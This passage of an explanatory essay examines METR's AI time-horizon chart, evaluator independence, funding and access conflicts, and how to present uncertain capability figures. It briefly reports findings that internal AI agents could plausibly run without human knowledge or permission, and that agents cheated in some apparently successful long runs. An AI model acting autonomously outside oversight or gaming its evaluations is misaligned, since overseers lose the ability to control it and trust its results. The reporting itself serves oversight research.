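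There is no causal evidence about the outside uses. None of the investment firms discussed earlier tied a particular trade to METR's numbers, and none of the government reports attached a consequence to a particular horizon. No study has compared similar investors or officials who did and did not see the chart. People can therefore judge whether the trend would have been a good guide, but not how much it influenced investment or policy, or whether those decisions turned out better than the alternatives.

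### What a reader could have inferred in 2025

At least one organisation, Epoch AI, interpreted the chart well at the time. In an essay soon after METR's paper, it asked why so few one-hour jobs were automated if AI had a one-hour horizon. It argued that the length of the horizon depends greatly on the kind of task. The same method applied to chess, for example, would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Roughly extrapolating, Epoch AI also estimated that the one-hour horizon would shrink to less than a minute if AI had to succeed 99% of the time.

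Epoch AI's other explanation was that models lacked context. A model could already write a decent email, but it did not know what its user had discussed with the recipient last week or wanted to say now. The essay therefore advised readers to pay more attention to the doubling time than to the current horizon. That advice proved sound, although the doubling time turned out to be shorter than the seven months the essay relied on.

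A careful reader in 2025 could have concluded that AI would soon handle much longer programming tasks if a program could check the result, and that improvement might well be faster than the headline rate, since the paper reported faster growth among recent models. The chart gave no basis for predicting when AI would do a particular company's work. The company deciding how many programmers to hire could sensibly have given agents small, checkable jobs, recorded how often staff had to step in, and repeated the test every few months, because the answer was likely to change within a year.

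## How outside use changes what evaluators measure and publish

The people who use METR's figures can influence METR, whether or not the figures change investments and policies. Evaluators need attention, money and cooperation, and these affect what they can test and how much they can tell the public.

### What a ranking did to law schools

The best-known study of how people respond to a public measure is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), about the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder drew on well over a hundred interviews about the ranking, mainly with deans, other administrators and professors.

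They argue that the ranking was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Even when two schools had almost the same score, applicants preferred the higher-ranked one, which could then admit stronger students and score better the next year. Part of the score came from a survey of academics and lawyers, who often knew little about distant schools and could rely on the previous ranking. Some universities also considered rank when funding their law schools. Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 fit this account, since rank affected both where students applied and whom schools admitted.

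Espeland and Sauder's other mechanism is commensuration. Deans began to think of their school as a position on a single scale and to concentrate on whatever would move it up. A school that aimed to give a legal education to working people with modest test scores got no credit for it.

Schools responded by shifting scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and by sending brochures to people who might answer the survey. Admissions and careers offices reorganised their work around the formula. Some schools gamed the formula, for example by hiring their own graduates for short periods so that the graduates would count as employed.

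AI developers are in a position similar to the law schools', and some choose tests or train for them in similar ways. Evaluators are more like the magazine, but the magazine earned its money from readers and did not need the law schools' goodwill. METR needs donors and needs the companies it evaluates to give it access, so both groups can reward or punish it for its measurements.

In November 2022 Yale Law School stopped giving *U.S. News* data for its law school ranking, and many other schools followed. The magazine changed its formula and kept ranking them, using public information. An AI evaluator could not do the same with an unreleased model if the developer refused access.

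Commensuration probably applies better to AI evaluation than the self-fulfilling prophecy does. Evaluators can focus their effort on a single well-known number, as law school deans did. But METR can replace its tasks when they stop working, as it did twice in 2026, while law schools could not change the magazine's ranking formula. Nobody has interviewed AI evaluators the way Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans, so most of the evidence comes from what evaluators disclose about themselves.

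### One number at every launch

Journalists can put a time horizon in a headline much more easily than a long risk assessment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that the AI agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down. This finding bears more directly on METR's purpose than any time horizon does, but it doesn't include a number that journalists can quote.

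Donors may notice publicity too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which thanks supporters and describes the work they paid for, lists one item under highlighted media, the New York Times profile. But most of the document is about METR's risk assessment, and it mentions time horizons only in a list of other research. If METR set its priorities by publicity, it would probably have given the time-horizon chart more space.

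New models also create demand for new figures, often at short notice. METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and warned that the model might be capable of more than the tests showed, because METR had worked quickly and used simple agent set-ups. Testing only at launch misses the stronger models that companies use internally. Mowshowitz points out that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace.

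METR now prefers to assess each company periodically, which it calls "much more promising" for judging the risks of misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. It still tests some models before launch, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The change makes METR's work less convenient for investors, because periodic assessments do not give them a score for each new product.

### The price of longer tasks

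Extending the time-horizon chart costs more as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer. Suppose an evaluator wants times from three successful human attempts at each of 30 tasks and pays people $100 an hour. If half of all attempts fail and take as long as the successful ones, it has to pay for 180 attempts, which costs $18,000 for every hour the average attempt takes.

| Length of each task | Cost of timing people |
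|---|---|
| 8 hours | $144,000 |
| 40 hours | $720,000 |
| 167 hours (one working month) | $3 million |

These prices are illustrative, but the cost doubles whenever the tasks double in length. If evaluators kept up with a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, their bill would grow tenfold in a year. Timing people on month-long tasks also takes at least a month, and by then the models have improved. This helps explain why METR has estimated, rather than measured, how long people take on most of its longest tasks.

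Cost also affects which skills evaluators measure. MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, asks agents to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Some of these projects would take people weeks, but the results are cheap to verify. METR found that agents were strong at this kind of work and significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. The skills that are cheapest to test are therefore among those AI is best at. Even on this kind of work, METR found that agents had cheated in some long runs that appeared successful, so staff still have to do some of the checking themselves.

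### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An evaluator that cannot raise enough money from donors may turn to the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise.

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's support. In December OpenAI unveiled o3, which scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support at the same time, but did not explain that OpenAI could see most of the problems and answers. A contractor then complained in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder reports that most of them had believed only Epoch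 AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it gets only the problems.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.
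- Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 launch.

The contract explains only part of the secrecy. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had limited what Epoch AI could disclose. But Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

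Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but told readers that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

The holdout set is a useful safeguard, but with 50 problems it can detect only a large advantage. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems has a 95% chance of scoring between about 13% and 37% on a random 50. OpenAI could also have learned what kinds of problem to train for without using any of the answers.

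In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's earlier score shows why the earlier score needed an independent check before anyone relied on it. The gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, because OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, and Epoch AI's set of problems had also changed.

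Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It kept taking OpenAI's money, and OpenAI commissioned a harder set of problems. A ban on company funding might have made the benchmark smaller or might have prevented it from existing. The undisclosed access did more damage than the funding, because readers had no reason to discount a score they took to be independent.

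### What evaluators give up for access

METR depends on AI companies for access rather than money, and this affected the terms of its Frontier Risk Report. METR let each company withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. A company that disliked the early findings could have left without readers finding out. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

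METR admits that needing good relationships with the companies also influenced its smaller decisions. Few organisations describe their own compromises this openly. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Buyers and investors would value such comparisons, but METR had a reason to avoid them that was unrelated to their accuracy.

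Still, METR had more freedom than in some earlier projects, where companies required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. For this report, companies received only a courtesy draft a week before publication.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access to Anthropic for its autumn 2026 assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

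METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure of acceleration | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | Values near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
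| The same index under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |

Anthropic's safety threshold uses a twofold speedup. Every range in the table includes values above and below two, so the public data are not enough to determine whether the company has met the threshold. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

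The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models. The benchmarks are also close to saturation.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Their agreement allowed METR to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

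There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since evidence about how to speed up AI research could help other companies do the same, which METR's supporters would not want either. But the redactions also covered the bottlenecks, which outsiders could use to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

METR disclosed other problems as well. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

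*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it showed METR. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

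Both descriptions fit 1.97, but only one suggests that the company is about to reach a threshold of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's access therefore let it correct an impression that outsiders could not have corrected.

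METR's assessment overlapped with Anthropic's preparations to sell shares. Anthropic announced METR's expanded access on 15 October and filed its prospectus on 26 October, while the evaluators were still at work. METR published the assessment on 5 November, three days after Anthropic amended the prospectus.

Anthropic therefore controlled which evidence reached investors as well as competitors. The offering gave it reasons both to disclose more and to disclose less, because evidence of faster research could attract buyers, while evidence that it had already crossed a safety threshold could bring legal trouble. There is no evidence that the offering influenced the redactions, and METR had started work more than two months before the filing.

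The claim spread quickly without its qualifications. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz took the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is possible, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

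### Jobs and friendships

AI companies want to hire people who can evaluate advanced AI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 to help found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents. Experience at an AI company makes evaluators better at their work, but those who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to criticise it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated, would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority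 it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

Evidence from finance suggests that job prospects can bias judgment. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies, but not the ratings of other companies they covered. METR's disclosure and second reviewer address this risk when an evaluator reports a job offer, but not when an evaluator only hopes for one.

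### Lessons from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the largest agencies have mostly charged the borrowers instead. A borrower can approach several agencies and choose the one it expects to give it the highest rating.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied a period when Moody's charged issuers for ratings and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. On average, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality.

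Reputation can restrain this bias. In 2003, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the US Federal Reserve, examined rating changes and found that the agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed any wish to please issuers. But John Griffin and Dragon Tang later studied the mortgage-era boom in complex debt products and found that a leading agency had often adjusted its model's results in the issuers' favour. Products with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Reputation seems to restrain bias less when the products are new and few outsiders can check the work, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

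More competition among evaluators might not help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that credit ratings from the two established agencies became more generous and less informative as a third, Fitch, gained market share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is adding evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Several evaluators can bring more expertise and check one another, but if the company chooses them, each also has a reason to be easier to work with than the others.

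The comparison with credit ratings has limits. METR receives no fee, so a favourable result brings it no revenue from Anthropic. Regulators also wrote credit ratings into financial rules, so many borrowers needed one. AI companies need a METR assessment much less, which gives them less reason to press for a generous result but also gives METR less power to insist on its terms. If governments attached legal duties to evaluations, companies would have much more to gain from a lenient evaluator.

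*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, draws lessons for AI auditing from oversight in finance, environmental protection and health. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, because their effect depends on how the audit system is designed.

How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected a group of factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI evaluators could adopt central payment fairly easily, but random assignment would be harder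 because few organisations have the skills and a company would have to give access to whichever one it was assigned.

### How evaluators defend their independence

METR relies on donations and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. It earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It also accepts free computing credits from AI companies, which it calls significant and which are harder to reconcile with full independence. Without them, an evaluator would have to raise more money or run fewer tests. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally, but METR's embedded team uses office space and equipment that Anthropic supplies, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

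Donors may also have preferences, and one who worries about catastrophic risks from AI might welcome an alarming result. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people have that worry. METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down, is evidence against a simple bias toward alarming results. So is Mowshowitz's observation that METR's staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

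METR has also published results that a company would not have wanted. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. It released both its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what changed.

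These publications are good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access, but weaker evidence about the criticisms it leaves out. Readers know that METR left some out only because it chose to say so. In an earlier review of Anthropic, METR had to assume on many points that the company was answering in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment from Anthropic. Lawmakers could then check METR's conclusion without publishing the company's research secrets, and METR would not have to risk its access by asking for more.

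## Presenting a figure so that its limits stay attached

METR has changed how it presents the time horizon several times since March 2025, usually to prevent a specific misreading. The image that spread that spring was titled "The length of tasks AIs can do is doubling every 7 months". Later versions mentioned software in the title and labelled the vertical axis as the time tasks take humans.

METR also changed its definition. Kwa and colleagues originally defined the measure as "the duration of tasks that models can complete" at a given rate of success, which a reader could take to mean the AI's own working time. On its chart page, which opened in February 2026, METR specifies "human expert completion time". METR begins the page's FAQ by answering "No" to the question of whether a time horizon is how long an agent can act autonomously.

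The page gives 80% horizons as well as 50% ones, which makes the success rate harder to overlook. In METR's January 2026 note, however, Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". He would prefer to measure it with a more flexible curve, but METR wanted a method that people could easily understand, and the suite had too few tasks to support a complicated one.

A title and an axis label stay with the image when someone copies it, but only people who visit the page see the answers there. Confidence intervals are also easy to miss. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that readers had to hover over the dot for Claude Opus 4.6 to find its interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

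In September 2025, METR replaced a graph that wrongly showed a confidence interval from zero to zero (METR, 2025). The graph came from a small study of whether AI-written code was good enough to merge, and none of the 18 attempts produced code that was good enough. A standard 95% interval for that result runs from zero to about 19%.

### "At least 16hrs"

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged task suite as "nearly saturated", meaning its tasks were almost too easy to tell the best models apart. METR added no warning about this to the chart until 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR announced the model's 50% time horizon as "at least 16hrs", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

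This was more careful than giving a single number, but "at least" suggests a firm minimum, and the lower end of the interval is about half that figure. The upper end is weakly supported because it is nearly twice the length of the suite's longest task. The lower end is better supported because the suite has many more tasks shorter than 8.5 hours.

The wording had mixed success. Panicked posts left out the 50% success rate, and Marcus dismissed concern about the limits of the test. Globaia kept the success rate and the 16-hour warning but reported the minimum as an estimate of about 17 hours.

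Publishing an interval can also backfire. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The newsletter Natural 20 wrote that the interval "stretches up to 98 hours", which it described as more than two full work weeks. The passage omits the lower end, and so presents METR's uncertainty as a sign of how powerful the model might be.

METR reported its conclusion about the next Mythos model in words. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. It concluded that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion is more useful for judging risk than "at least 16hrs" because it describes what the model probably can't do.

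### What readers and journalists keep

Evaluators may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people and published the results in *PNAS* in 2020. Participants read short texts containing a number, on topics such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only the number, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment used an article on the BBC News website.

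People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when they read about the uncertainty in words. This is good evidence for publishing ranges. But the researchers measured what people thought just after reading, so the results do not show whether readers would include the range when repeating the number to someone else.

A randomised trial by Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2019) is more informative about retelling. It used 312 press releases about health research from nine press offices. The researchers adjusted the headline and main claim of some releases to match the strength of the evidence. They added an explicit caveat about cause and effect to others, made both changes to a third group, and left the rest alone. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

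| What they looked for in the news | By the group each release was assigned to | By what each release actually said |
|---|---|---|
| Headline that matches the evidence | 56%, against 52% without the change | 60%, against 32% |
| Explicit caveat | 15%, against 10% without the change | 20%, against 0% |

The differences between the assigned groups are small, partly because press officers also began to write more cautiously in releases that were supposed to stay unchanged. The last column shows larger differences, but that comparison is no longer randomised, so other features of the releases may explain part of them.

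The last column still suggests that a condition belongs in the headline and claim, not in a separate statement. When a release's headline and claim matched the evidence, most news headlines did too. Four out of five stories dropped a caveat that was in a separate statement, and journalists did not add one when the release had none.

Caveats seem to be effective when readers see them. In four experiments, Lewis Bott and colleagues (2019) showed people news stories with and without caveats. The caveats made the researchers in the stories seem more cautious and did not make the stories less interesting.

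Readers can interpret a range wishfully, as with the 98 hours. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) found that people's existing views influenced which values within a range they considered most likely. The effect was weaker when the researchers made clear how likely the different values were. Anyone presenting a range should therefore indicate which values are more plausible.

### Growth on a logarithmic axis

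People are poor at extending exponential growth by intuition. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked participants to continue exponential series shown as numbers or graphs. Often, two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

A logarithmic axis, like the one on METR's chart, makes exponential growth look like a straight line, but many people misread it. Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths. About 84% of those who saw a linear axis correctly answered a basic question about the graph, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions.

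A linear axis would not solve METR's problem, however. On a chart 20 centimetres tall with Opus 4.6 at the top at 12 hours, a model with a four-minute horizon would be about one millimetre from the bottom, and readers could not see the long record that makes the trend convincing.

Wording can help more. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) found that people underestimated the spread of a disease less when they read its doubling time instead of its growth rate. People did best when the researchers described the benefit of slowing the disease as time gained. METR already uses doubling times, and it could also state how long reaching the next milestone would take. For example, going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours would take about 27 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 14 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

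### Whether experts do better

Most of these participants were members of the public. Investors and officials usually have more training, but training does not reliably prevent the same errors. Duncan Menge and colleagues (2018) asked members of the Ecological Society of America to interpret graphs, and 623 completed the survey. On the main measure, 93% interpreted graphs with linear axes correctly, compared with 56% for graphs with logarithmic axes.

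Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth (2012) asked 257 academic economists to predict outcomes from regression results, which economists use all the time. Those who saw the results in the usual format thought the outcomes were much more predictable than they were. Those who saw only a graph of the individual data points did better. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policy professionals paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals when revising their beliefs.

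The findings about misunderstanding therefore probably apply to investors and officials, but the finding about trust may not. An official who must defend a decision to opponents may prefer a single number even if a range seems just as honest, and a fund manager trying to persuade clients can choose the end of the range that helps. None of these experiments used AI capability figures, so nobody has tested the rules below on the people who use METR's chart professionally.

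### Six design rules

1. Put the conditions in the number's name. The trial of press releases supports this most directly, since news headlines tended to follow the wording of the main claim. Doctors do something similar with "five-year survival rate", which is hard to quote without the five years. METR's "50%-time-horizon" includes the success rate, but people can easily shorten it to "time horizon".
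2. Publish a range as the headline. It costs little trust and discourages rankings that the data cannot support. In July 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3. But Grok 4's interval ran from 48 minutes to 3 hours 52 minutes, it came out ahead in only about three-quarters of METR's resamples, and its 80% horizon was shorter than o3's.
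3. Mark where the test stops working. METR could shade the region above 16 hours and draw an arrow there instead of a dot, so that the warning stays with every copy of the image. It should do this before a model reaches the region. The evidence comes only from a few retellings, such as Globaia's, which kept the warning.
4. Show several domains together. In 2025 METR analysed nine other benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. The best horizons differed by a factor of more than 100, and doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four. METR published this separately, and the investors and officials discussed earlier kept quoting the software trend, so the domains probably need to share one image.
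5. Pair the figure with results from real work. The economists' results suggest that people judge uncertainty better when they can see individual outcomes. METR's chart page already plots each task by its success rate, and Fithian recommends publishing a model's full success curve beside its horizon. Results from inside companies would help too, but they have to come from the same model. Naam's gap between benchmark and workplace was four times larger when he did not match the models.
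6. State what the figure cannot support. When METR announced its trial of AI coding tools, it posted a list headed "What we're NOT saying", which warned that the setting did not represent all software engineering. Bott's experiments suggest that such a list will make readers more cautious. But most journalists will leave it out, and sceptics repeated the trial's result without its context anyway, so the list cannot replace the other five rules.

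### A rewritten announcement

METR's announcement of the Mythos Preview result could have followed these rules like this:

> In METR's tests, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% success point of at least 8.5 hours on self-contained software tasks that a program can score. The tests cannot set an upper limit. The 50% success point is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, but measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so METR cannot rank this model against others in that range. For most tasks of eight hours or more, METR estimated the human time. The result does not show how long the model can run unattended, how much of an experienced employee's job it can do, or how capable later models will be.

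| Caveat | Where the reader finds it |
|---|---|
| Hours are human hours | First sentence |
| 50% success | First sentence |
| Mostly software | First sentence |
| Self-contained tasks that a program scores | First sentence for "self-contained", second paragraph for the scoring |
| Timed people had little context | First sentence ("newcomer"), explained in the second paragraph |
| Wide uncertainty for single models | First paragraph, with details in the second |
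| Forecast needs the trend to continue | Makes no forecast, and warns against inferring one |

A journalist would probably shorten this to "at least 8.5 hours", but the data would still support that minimum, unlike METR's original minimum of 16 hours.

With the rewrite, readers who remember 12 hours for Opus 4.6 may think that Mythos Preview is worse, so METR would have to quote the lower end for every model, which was 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6. A low minimum could also reassure people who care about danger, so the sentence about the missing upper limit has to stay beside it. METR would also need to add the same model's results from other domains and from real work, which the announcement doesn't include.

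### Calibrated words and other standards

Some conclusions about AI are not numerical, so evaluators have to express their uncertainty in words. In November 2026, METR (2026) published observations from September about Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It also said that its belief in a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks rested mainly on one training-speed task and information from Anthropic.

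METR does not give a probability for "unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, publishes a scale for such words. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" no more than 33%. The panel rates its confidence in a finding separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

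Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when a published scale defines them. David Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC sentences in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. METR could therefore write "unlikely (below 33%)", if that is the range it intends.

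METR's November update used a different verbal scale that placed models above or below a "bar" for designing evaluations. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from those labels and extrapolate it to 2037. The labels also make progress hard to track. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles for using numbers to judge research. It recommends using numbers to support expert judgment, reviewing indicators regularly because people adapt to them, and avoiding false precision, such as quoting journal rankings to three decimal places. A time horizon of "4 hours 49 minutes" is also falsely precise when its interval runs from under two hours to more than 20.

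Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing for mathematical models that inform policy. Besides checking how much the result changes when an assumption does, auditors look for hidden assumptions, ask who benefits from the model, and consider whether it answers the right question.

METR already does the narrower kind of check. In a March 2026 note (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry estimates that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Correcting for errors in the human times would also lower the 50% horizons, but might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics in the November update. An auditor would also ask whether a government worried about cyberattacks should use a horizon based on general software tasks at all.

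There is little evidence that either the manifesto or sensitivity auditing has changed how people use numbers. The evidence for reporting standards is better. In medicine, the CONSORT checklist lists what researchers should report about a randomised trial. A 2012 review led by Lucy Turner, covering more than 16,000 trials, compared journals that endorsed the checklist with those that did not. The endorsing journals had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 measures, although many of the differences were uncertain and important details were often still missing. Better journals may also be more likely to endorse a checklist.

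AI evaluators have begun to write similar standards, and METR has contributed to two of them. STREAM lists what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 opens with the kind of disclosure that such a standard encourages. It states that METR worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

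These standards apply to people who run or publish evaluations. An investment firm that quotes the result has no such checklist, but it could use the seven caveats as one.

### Public correction

When someone misuses British government statistics, the UK Statistics Authority and its regulatory arm can publish a letter explaining what was wrong, though they cannot fine a minister. In February 2022, the authority's chair, David Norgrove, criticised the government for claiming that crime had fallen by 14%. The figure excluded fraud and computer misuse, and with those included, crime had risen by 14%. Ministers had dropped a caveat about what the number covered, much as the White House economists did when they quoted METR's trend without mentioning software.

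Public letters do not always work. In 2016 the authority said Vote Leave's claim that Britain sent the European Union £350 million a week was misleading because it ignored the money Britain got back, but the campaign kept using it. Norgrove wrote to Boris Johnson in 2017 when he repeated a version of the claim. A 2018 survey by King's College London and Ipsos found that 42% of people who had heard the claim still believed it.

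Letters may do more to prevent misuse than to repair it. Before the 2012 American elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a randomly chosen group of state legislators, warning that their reputations could suffer if fact-checkers caught them making false statements. These legislators were substantially less likely to have their accuracy publicly questioned than legislators who got no such letter. But few legislators in either group were caught, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

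AI capability figures have no comparable regulator. METR could write public letters itself, naming the document and supplying a corrected sentence. It knows the figures in detail, but it has less authority than a statistics regulator and more to lose, since it needs the cooperation of some of the companies it might criticise. An academic body or a group of evaluators would have more freedom. Either could start with official reports and investment research, where a named author can correct the text and other people are likely to copy the error.

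### Whether anyone would repeat a careful figure

A more careful METR chart might have attracted much less attention. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should perhaps have led with its results on the messier half of its longer tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. The article adds that the benchmark would then not have had the same impact. That loss would have made it harder for METR to warn the public about fast progress, which is one of its aims.

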